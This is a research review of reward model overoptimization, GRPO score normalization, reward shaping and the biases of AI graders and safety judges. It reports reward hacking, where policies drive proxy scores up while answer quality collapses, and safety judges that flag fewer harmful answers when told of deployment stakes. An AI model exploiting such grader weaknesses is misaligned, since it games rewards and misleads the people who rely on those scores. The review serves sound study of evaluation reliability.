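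The online summary *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* reports that a penalty on KL divergence did not change the policy's gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty can therefore stop the policy earlier on the curve of gold score against distance, but it doesn't raise the curve. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimisation, so distances from the two methods are not comparable.

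Later work supports the general shape of the curve more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found the same pattern in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites an analysis showing that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n-style methods. That class can't cover every pattern of error, since in the table above true quality never falls when the rare flaw is absent.

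Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The gain in the gold score grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

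where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks a decline. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The rule fitted the experiments closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

Aouad and colleagues derive the limit from a model in which someone uses a limited number of comparisons to pick among answers of random quality. Uncertainty about which answers are better is enough to produce the limit, even if the grader doesn't systematically prefer bad answers. But this study, too, uses a gold model in place of people, so neither set of experiments can detect faults that the gold model shares with the proxy.

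### Where high scores stop meaning better answers

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether changing the reward could delay the decline. They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the starting model. When they used the reward model's raw score as the reward, the score kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass through the training data, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, was 0.1%.

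Their alternative, *Preference as Reward* (PAR), is

reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

where y_ref is the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The subtraction removes any prompt offset, and by the Bradley–Terry formula the result is the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. It can't exceed 1, and it flattens as the gap grows. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

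Flattening the top made sense because the reward model's predicted chance of winning tracked the win rate found by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. A predicted chance of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of just 1.4 between the two scores, so much of the range that a policy can reach in training may be a poor guide to quality.

With PAR, the adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 70.8%. Rescaling each reward by the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%, but that method's win rate declined in a second pass through the data, while PAR's held up. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, perhaps because those limits rise with the average. GPT-5-nano judged the later experiments, and two of the researchers checked 200 of its comparisons. They preferred the trained policy's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

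PAR's benefit varied across models and algorithms. With GRPO (described below), Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with PAR. Qwen3 4B showed no sustained decline on either reward and finished slightly higher on the raw one. Fu and colleagues also found that PAR barely improved the best checkpoint, so it mainly gives developers more time to stop training before quality falls.

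Unreliable high scores are probably only part of the explanation. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards made the critic unstable. Bounding the reward mattered less with GRPO, possibly because GRPO has no critic.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that high scores were unreliable when they expanded a set of training prompts at ByteDance. Adding 5 million new prompts to an existing million did not improve results. Their grader compared each answer with a reference and returned a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equally good. The reference was a known solution for reasoning tasks and, for other tasks, the best of several answers from the starting model, as chosen by another reward model. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above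 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references, and the problem became more frequent and more severe as scores rose.

Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of prompts, after normalising scores within each subject area, and added them to the original million. They also started training with coding, then gradually added mathematics and finally everything else, because a policy has more trouble exploiting unit tests and known solutions than a general preference score. Together the changes raised one overall test score by 1.1 points. For each method they picked the best of up to 40 checkpoints by test score, so luck probably inflates both methods' scores, though much of that inflation should cancel in the difference.

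### Small gaps become full-strength signals

*GRPO*, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses only the differences among answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, the grader scores them, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero have a larger effect. Subtracting the mean removes any offset shared by all the answers to a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, which causes problems when the scores are compressed.

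| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 4.50, 4.50, 4.50, 4.52 | 4.505 | 0.0087 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 4.50, 4.50, 4.50, 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the last row doesn't divide by zero.)

A gap of 0.02 points thus has as much influence as a gap of 4. If the small gap is real, the policy moves in the right direction, but further than the difference justifies. If the gap is noise, the policy moves just as far in a random direction. A grader that rounds to whole or half points would give all four answers the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Extra decimals are therefore useful only if they carry information. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with just two answers,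 the division leaves only the sign of the difference.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the problem by splitting each score into true quality and noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. If true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.01, noise makes up 80% of the variance in the advantages. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up 0.04%. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so both groups end up with the same total variance. In the paper's experiments, leaving out this division improved results when the rewards were finely graded and noisy, and had little effect when they were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, a prompt with a tenth of the reward variance has ten times the minimum noise in its updates.

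Giving an unreliable reward a small weight doesn't necessarily make it harmless. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents earned a reward for completing a task and a smaller one for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, only the prediction reward varied. Because rewards were normalized within each group, the prediction reward's weight appeared in both the numerator and the denominator and cancelled out. Varying the weight over a tenfold range made no clear difference, and training collapsed every time. Bounding rewards, as PAR does, has the same limitation, because normalization can enlarge small differences between bounded rewards.

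Dividing scores by a group's standard deviation is much less dangerous when the grader only marks answers right or wrong. In a group of eight answers with at least one right and one wrong, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division magnifies score differences in one group at most about 1.5 times as much as in another. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with recommendations scored by the share of people who named an item. If only one list in a group matches an item, and only one of 40 people named that item, that person's vote can count as much as all 40 votes would in another group. The paper describes this as a worst case, and one of its models trained well despite it.

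In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters learned school mathematics from right-or-wrong rewards. It reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards or its adjustment for length. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how the three methods handle the standard deviation of a group's scores. GRPO divides by it, while Dr. GRPO skips the division. A 0.02-point gap therefore stays small under Dr. GRPO, but prompts with widely spread scores dominate training, even if the grader merely uses a larger unit for them. DAPO drops groups whose standard deviation is zero, which removes exact ties but leaves near-ties in place.

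### Win rates in place of scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to GRPO magnifying small gaps between scores. Common reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images made from the same prompt. During training, the scores kept rising while the images became visibly worse. The decline came sooner with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward, whose scores were less tightly clustered. Two reward models are too few to establish that clustering caused the earlier decline, since they also differ in other ways.

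The proposed remedy replaces scores with win rates. A pairwise grader compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of the other images it beats. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, which raised grading time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. On UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow their prompts, the original generator scored 61.3. Training on UnifiedReward's scores raised this to 63.6, and training on the pairwise grader's win rates raised it to 69.5.

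Another experiment kept UnifiedReward as the grader but converted its scores into win rates. This substantially reduced the visible decline in image quality and raised the benchmark result to 64.3. The conversion therefore accounts for 0.7 points of the 5.8-point advantage over ordinary scores, and the change of grader accounts for the other 5.1.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the wider spread of win rates. But their method also divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels the extra spread. Scores of 4.50, 4.50, 4.50 and 4.52 become win rates of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are the same as before. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight without ties, the best image always has an advantage of 1.53, whereas with raw scores it can reach 2.65. Most of the gain on the benchmark probably comes from better judgments, as when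 GPT-5 compared answers directly in Landesberg's test. Some noise in those judgments is tolerable, since flipping 10% of the verdicts at random lowered the result only from 69.5 to 67.9.

### A reward that stayed close to the truth

Rising scores can also reflect real improvement. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics problems, using a grader that never saw the correct answers. The grader, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, outputs the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". They then fitted two constants on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that answers with a reward of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time, and kept the constants fixed. They also checked all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training against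 an answer key, but these checks did not affect the reward.

The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The scores rose because the answers got better. On a separate test, accuracy went from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. The researchers also left out the division by the standard deviation, which kept small differences in probability small. This mattered because in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and any large gap between their rewards would have been misleading.

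The experiment doesn't show that calibration prevents drift. A comparison grader used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from the letters of the two options. Its average reward was further from the truth, at 0.09 to 0.13 below, but also fairly stable. The policy trained on it reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference between the two policies could be due to chance. The policy was also far smaller than its grader, and a stronger policy or a longer run might have found faults in the grader that this one didn't.

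The grader was less well calibrated on problems that the policy mostly failed. In a run on these problems, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. A grader that expects problems of ordinary difficulty would make this kind of error. It accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run, so it was too generous but did not become more generous. A developer who checks only whether the gap between scores and accuracy is growing would miss this kind of inflation.

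Agnihotri and Kapoor could distinguish improvement from inflation because they recorded a measure of correctness that the policy was not training on. This independent check is the part of the study that transfers best to other settings. For essays or advice, which have no answer key, people would have to rate a sample of the policy's new answers during training.

### Training the grader to use more of its scale

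*RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced compression by training the grader itself. The grader scores generated videos from 1 to 5. It first writes a rubric for the request without seeing the video, then scores each criterion by the probability-weighted mean of the five possible ratings. Training used 480 pairs of videos with human ratings. On 240 other videos, the standard deviation of the grader's scores rose from 0.457 to 1.332, and their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.240 to 0.505. Its average score fell from 0.610 to 0.164 points above the human average.

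The grader learned to tell the videos apart better, as shown by the higher correlation between its scores and the human ratings. Tripling every score's distance from the average would have widened the spread but left the correlation unchanged. By the slope formula given earlier, the grader's scores now rise about six times as much for the same increase in human rating, with a factor of 2.9 from the wider spread and 2.1 from the higher correlation.

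The grader's scores are now more spread out than its accuracy justifies. If each score were the best guess of the human rating, the slope of the human ratings on the grader's scores would be 1. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2, so the slope is at most 0.505 × 2 / 1.332, or 0.76.

The training method may have contributed. One of its rewards was σ(score of the preferred video − score of the other), so a grader could increase its reward by exaggerating the gap between the two scores. The first stage of training used this reward for both the rubrics and the scoring. Tang and colleagues saw the risk, and in the second stage they used the reward only to improve the rubrics and trained the scoring to match the size of the gaps between human ratings.

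Tang and colleagues trained a video generator on the new grader's scores with GRPO. Imaging quality rose from 0.640 to 0.653 with the new grader and to 0.648 with VideoReward, an existing reward model. The text score on the same benchmark rose from 0.428 to 0.446 with the new grader but fell to 0.392 with VideoReward. They argue that compressed scores leave training with almost no signal. That is true if rounding creates ties or if the algorithm doesn't divide by the scores' standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, so tripling every gap between scores leaves the advantages unchanged. The better results therefore more likely come from the grader's improved judgment than from its wider range.

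## How the errors of AI graders differ from those of human raters

The standard references on human rater errors are Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) and Myford and Wolfe (2003, 2004). They cover leniency, severity, central tendency and halo, in which the rater's overall impression affects every sub-score. Human raters also drift, becoming stricter or more generous over a marking session.

Supervisors often rate employees leniently. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compares published rating distributions from firms with five-level scales. Supervisors in these firms hardly ever used the lowest two levels and gave most employees the middle level or the one above it.

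Supervisors can judge an employee accurately and still give a lenient rating. They may like the employee, want to protect a bonus or wish to avoid an argument, and economists model them as balancing accuracy against concern for the person they rate. Buyers on online marketplaces face similar pressure, because a bad rating can lead to a dispute or retaliation. Researchers call the rise in average ratings that can follow *reputation inflation*.

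Most of these causes can't apply to a model that grades an anonymous answer, because it has no working relationship to protect and doesn't get tired. Each call normally starts afresh, so scores can drift over a session only if earlier material stays in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, old scores in the prompt lowered most judges' ratings. Two other causes could still apply. Weak evidence pulls any rater's scores towards what the rater expects, and a model may have learned its expectations from human writing, which tends to avoid very harsh assessments. Rilke and Sliwka favour the second explanation but don't test it.

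### Chief executives, job applicants and a bonus

Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. With ordinary labels from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% of executives got the middle rating and almost none got the lowest. Those ratings could be reasonable, since the labels set no standard. They then told the model to give a 1 to the worst 20% of the group, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on, but it gave a 1 to 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%.

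Weak evidence about each executive could explain why the model placed almost none in the lowest fifth, but not why its ratings skewed high. Ratings divided equally among the fifths would average 3.0, and the model's averaged 3.57.

Rating several executives in one prompt spread the ratings more widely. But in groups of five, only 0.8% of them still received the lowest rating, and the average rose to about 3.7.

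Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write 540 job applications at five set levels of quality and then rate them. Rating five at a time lowered the average by 0.27 points with the ordinary labels and by 0.49 points with labels that told the model to give each rating to a fifth of the applications. With the ordinary labels, the average gap between the rating and the intended quality shrank from 0.75 to 0.51 levels. With the fifths, the model gave each rating to about 20% of the applications, as instructed. Seeing applications side by side apparently helped the model recognise the weak ones. But the same model wrote and rated them, and differences between real applications may be harder to spot.

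The final test compares GPT-5-mini with human raters. In an earlier experiment, workers typed the text in 100 images, and other participants rated each worker from 0 to 100 after seeing the results for only ten images. Raters who knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus gave 9.7 points more for the same results. When GPT-5-mini got the same information, mentioning the bonus changed its ratings by less than 0.1 points.

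For a worker who got three of the ten images right, the fitted ratings are about 35 from people with no bonus at stake, 45 from people with one, and 36 from the model in both cases. The average worker got 42.5% right, so the model's rating was about halfway between this worker's score of 30% and the average, which was close to the best estimate available. People with no bonus at stake were also about right on average, but individual raters varied widely. The model's typical error was 8.9 points smaller than people's without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one.

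Information about consequences can affect a model's verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three safety judges what would happen to the model whose answers they were checking. DeepSeek-R1 32B flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers when given no information about consequences, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. Sympathy for the rated model is a poor explanation, because a warning that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown lowered the share that the same judge flagged by only 2.3 percentage points. The judges reacted to the prompt's wording, but not as a person with something to protect would.

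### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's essay audit tested AI judges for the classic rater effects on a much larger scale. He fixed the hypotheses before collecting data, then made 110,571 calls to twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The judges marked the 977 Brazilian practice essays described earlier and 1,400 English school essays, 350 from each of four sets in a public corpus called ASAP. Two trained people had scored each English essay, so the AI scores can be compared directly with human ones.

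Eleven of the twelve judges were stricter than the human reference on the Brazilian essays. The judges' averages ranged from 189 points below the reference (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B), a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The reference marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them. Different human markers could therefore have changed how many judges count as strict, but not the spread between the judges.

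The English results are more reliable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, leaving eleven judges, and all eleven were stricter than the trained raters on all four sets. In the table, "severity" is how far the average judge scored below the humans, as a share of the score range. The "spread ratio" is the standard deviation of the judges' severities divided by that of the two trained raters. The errors are root-mean-square differences measured in each set's own points, so they are comparable only within a row.

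| English set | Severity | Spread ratio | Compression | Error of best judge | Error between the two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 14.6 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 14% | 11.0 | No | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 31% | 7.6 | Yes | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 8% | 8.7 | Reversed | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The AI judges differed in severity 8 to 15 times as much as the trained human raters did. The human figure comes from only two raters per set, whose average scores differed by at most 1% of the range. Those raters had trained for the task, while the judges had only a condensed scoring guide in the prompt. Untrained people might differ much more, so the ratio doesn't show that models vary more than people in general.

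Judges were much more consistent with themselves than with one another. On the Brazilian essays, differences in severity between judges made up 16.7% of the variance in scores, disagreements about particular essays 14.3%, and variation between repeated calls 7.8%. Much of the variation between calls came from the sampling temperature of 0.7. Nine judges gave reasonably repeatable scores with a single call, and the other three needed two calls.

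Sunkavalli also expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with humans. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but each swap could have been due to chance. The test could detect only large changes, so smaller ones remain possible.

To avoid mistaking regression to the mean for compression, he grouped the English essays by the first human's scores and compared the judges with the second human. On sets 1 and 7, every judge was harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. The median increase in harshness across the quality range was 0.72 points on set 1, where scores span 5 points, and 3.28 points on set 7, where they span 12. Set 2 showed no such pattern. On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the typical judge was more generous to the stronger essays. Compression therefore depends on the combination of task, rubric and scale, so a developer has to check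 for it on the work being graded.

### A halo result that reversed

Sunkavalli measured halo by using a Rasch model to account for essay quality and rater severity, then calculating how strongly the unexplained parts of each rater's sub-scores correlated with one another. In the planned comparison, the average correlation was 0.26 for the AI judges and 0.15 for the human raters. But the judges gave five sub-scores to Brazilian essays, while the human raters gave different sub-scores to English essays.

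He therefore had the judges score the same English sub-scores as the humans, which took another 7,700 calls, and fitted one model to the judges and humans together. The result reversed, with the median judge now showing a smaller halo than either human. On set 7 the median judge's halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans, and on set 8 it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

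The joint model may have made the humans look worse. Its estimate of an essay's quality mostly follows the AI judges, because there are eleven of them and only two humans. When a human thinks better of an essay than the judges do, all of that human's sub-scores are higher than the model predicts, which looks like halo. The same humans had halo values of only 0.00 to 0.26 in a model fitted to their scores alone. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, and nobody can yet say whether models or people have more halo.

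When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion of the Brazilian essays in a separate call, halo fell for five of them, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Version changes, corrections and monitoring

An AI grader's severity can change overnight if the provider replaces the model, whereas a human marker's may drift over a season. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays and found that the newer model was stricter in three pairs and more lenient in two. The average score rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. It fell by 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. He had predicted that agreement with humans would stay the same and hide these shifts, but agreement, measured by weighted kappa, also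 changed detectably in four of the five pairs.

Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift takes about 100 essays. Monitoring kappa can also reveal a large shift, but it doesn't show whether scores went up or down.

Sunkavalli then corrected the judges' scores using human-marked anchor essays. Subtracting each judge's average offset reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154, though the difference from 160 could be due to chance. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the humans about individual essays.

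These errors affect which essays pass. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. Correcting its offset with 100 anchors changed these figures to 10% and 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. On English set 1, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, essays that the second human passed but the median uncorrected judge failed made up 66% of the total. Those that the second human passed but the first human failed made up 4%.

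### Strictness depends on the task

Models have differed substantially in severity in every comparison so far, but whether they are stricter or more lenient than people depends on what they grade. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. The models were usually too strict, especially on grammar and conventions. On a scale of 1 to 5, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored learners' grammar 1.04 points too low, but the cohesion of the same essays only 0.12 too low. On another collection, where overall scores ranged from 1 to 6, its scores were 0.39 points too low with a short prompt and 0.05 too low with the full rubric.

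An AI judge's severity on one rubric is a poor guide to its severity on another, even for the same essays. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score for the Brazilian essays instead of five sub-scores, shifts in the judges' severity ranged from 0.79 human standard deviations in one direction to 0.41 in the other. Rewording the English instructions reversed which judge was more severe in about 22% of pairs, compared with about 6% for the Portuguese instructions.

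Llama 3.1 70B's scores varied less than the human scores on all ten traits that Kucia and colleagues examined. Noise in the human scores may explain part of that gap, since it widens their spread. Still, the result fits the compression that Sunkavalli found on two of his English sets.

Sachdeva and Boudol built a hate speech scale from the models' answers alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but the most extreme questions were much further from the mild ones than on the human scale.

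Evidence on length is also mixed. In one collection of essays in Kucia and colleagues' data, length correlated at 0.71 with human scores and 0.47 with Llama's. In another, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.33. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three AI judges rate how wordy 25 chatbots were. The AI judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the people's at 0.44. But the people rated only 300 of the 2,500 answers, and their averages for each chatbot had a reliability of 0.31. Correcting for this low reliability would raise 0.44 to about 0.79, so the large gap may mostly reflect how few human ratings there were.

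### Humans and models struggle with different cases

Two groups of raters can agree on which work is good and still find different cases hard to rate. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 small open models. Both groups rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers counted a case as hard if its ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions.

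Human raters' and AI graders' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their measures of difficulty correlated at only 0.09. Weak graders don't explain the difference, because between the three human experts and the seven largest models, the correlation was 0.69 for quality and still 0.09 for difficulty. With so few raters, chance partly determines which cases look hard, which lowers the correlation for difficulty.

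The models and people differed most clearly in which criteria they found hard to grade. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group if its difficulty was above that group's overall median. By this measure, 75% of cases on consistency with the article were hard for the models, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Small models may find it harder to check every claim against the source, while people may have less uniform standards for good organisation. The study covers only summaries and judges with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may not have the same weakness.

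The result means that disagreement among AI judges is a poor guide to where humans disagree, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to send doubtful cases to a human. Cases that were easy for people and hard for the models made up 23% of the total, close to the 25% expected if the two measures of difficulty were unrelated and each was split at its median.

### Errors that several judges share

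Using a panel of judges should help if each makes its own mistakes. Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the *effective number of judges*, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent judges that would reduce the variance by the same amount. The variance never falls below ρσ², however many judges join the panel. Averaging doesn't reduce a severity that all judges share. Averaging all eleven judges in Sunkavalli's English test would still leave scores below the human ones by about 19% of the range.

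*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

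Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46. The best reliable method of weighting the votes closed only 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

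Kohli also estimated that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as panels of models. This comparison favours people, because the majority of 100 human labels defined the right answer. If most people make the same mistake, it counts as correct, and the models that avoid it count as wrong. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item, which hides any tendency of particular people to err together. It is well established that models share errors, but less certain that they share more errors than people do.

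More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models, with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

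Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for part of the higher figure. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 5% of the pairs, their measured errors would correlate at 0.33, because all the judges would usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for the small models, but those models make so many errors of their own that wrong labels have less effect on it.

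Agreement among AI judges can't reveal a bias they all share. Contreras describes a possible case, in which chatbots' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings of their behaviour but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant, and the same comparison on four other traits gave no result as clear. The finding is a reason to check AI judges against people, but it doesn't prove a shared bias.

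Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone.

Shared errors also make differences between systems look more certain than they are. In tests on one part of the benchmark, each sample had 100 pairs of answers and votes from the ten small judges. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

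## What changes when the grader is updated or replaced

A grader's scores can drift when the provider releases a new version of the model, a developer edits the grading prompt, or the software that delivers the prompt changes. Random variation between runs can look like drift too, so a new version has changed the grading only if its scores differ from the old version's by more than the scores from two runs of the same version differ from each other.

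### Noise in a judge that stays the same

Evaluators usually try to make a judge's verdicts repeatable by fixing the model version (*pinning*) and setting the temperature to 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which repeated verdicts differed from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four pinned judges ten times each, at temperature 0, on answers from ten models. On Arena-Hard, the judges compared each answer with one from a fixed model. On MT-Bench, they scored answers from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari recorded which of two models led on each question. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge gave different results. For MT-Bench, it covers only the opening question of each conversation.

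| Judge | Arena-Hard verdicts that differed | MT-Bench leads that differed | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.4% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.2% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 14.7% | 7.64 |

The newer Sonnet was more consistent between runs than the older one on Arena-Hard but less consistent on MT-Bench, so updating a grader can change its noise as well as its scores. The noise was concentrated in close calls. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Most of this variation averaged out over 500 questions, and no model's overall win or loss against the fixed model ever changed. But in 53% of the pairs of Sonnet 4.6 runs, the two runs had different sets of models in the top five.

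Rankings from Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differed by more than the variation between runs of the same version. Two runs of the same version had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, while the correlation between the two versions' rankings was 0.78.

Nobody outside the provider can see why a pinned judge's scores vary. Ayyagari suggests that rounding errors depend on which other requests the servers process at the same time, and that different machines may calculate slightly differently, but tested neither explanation. If the provider sometimes returned stored replies, the true noise is higher than the table shows, and Haiku's scores may be less stable than they appear.

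### Do newer judges grade more strictly?

Many developers expect a newer judge to be harsher. Zhang and Yang tested this with 348 machine learning research proposals based on conference submissions. Human reviewers had rated each proposal's soundness and identified its defects. Zhang and Yang fixed their main analyses in advance and had consecutive versions of three open models score the proposals with the same prompt. They later added two pairs of commercial models, bringing the total to 14,882 calls.

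Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws. In the table, shifts and separation are in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the difference between a judge's average scores for the sound and the flawed anchors.

| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, 3.6 27B | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88, 3.17 |
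| Gemma 3 27B, 4 31B | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00, 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73, 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 3.52, 3.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | not tested | 1.78, 2.12 |

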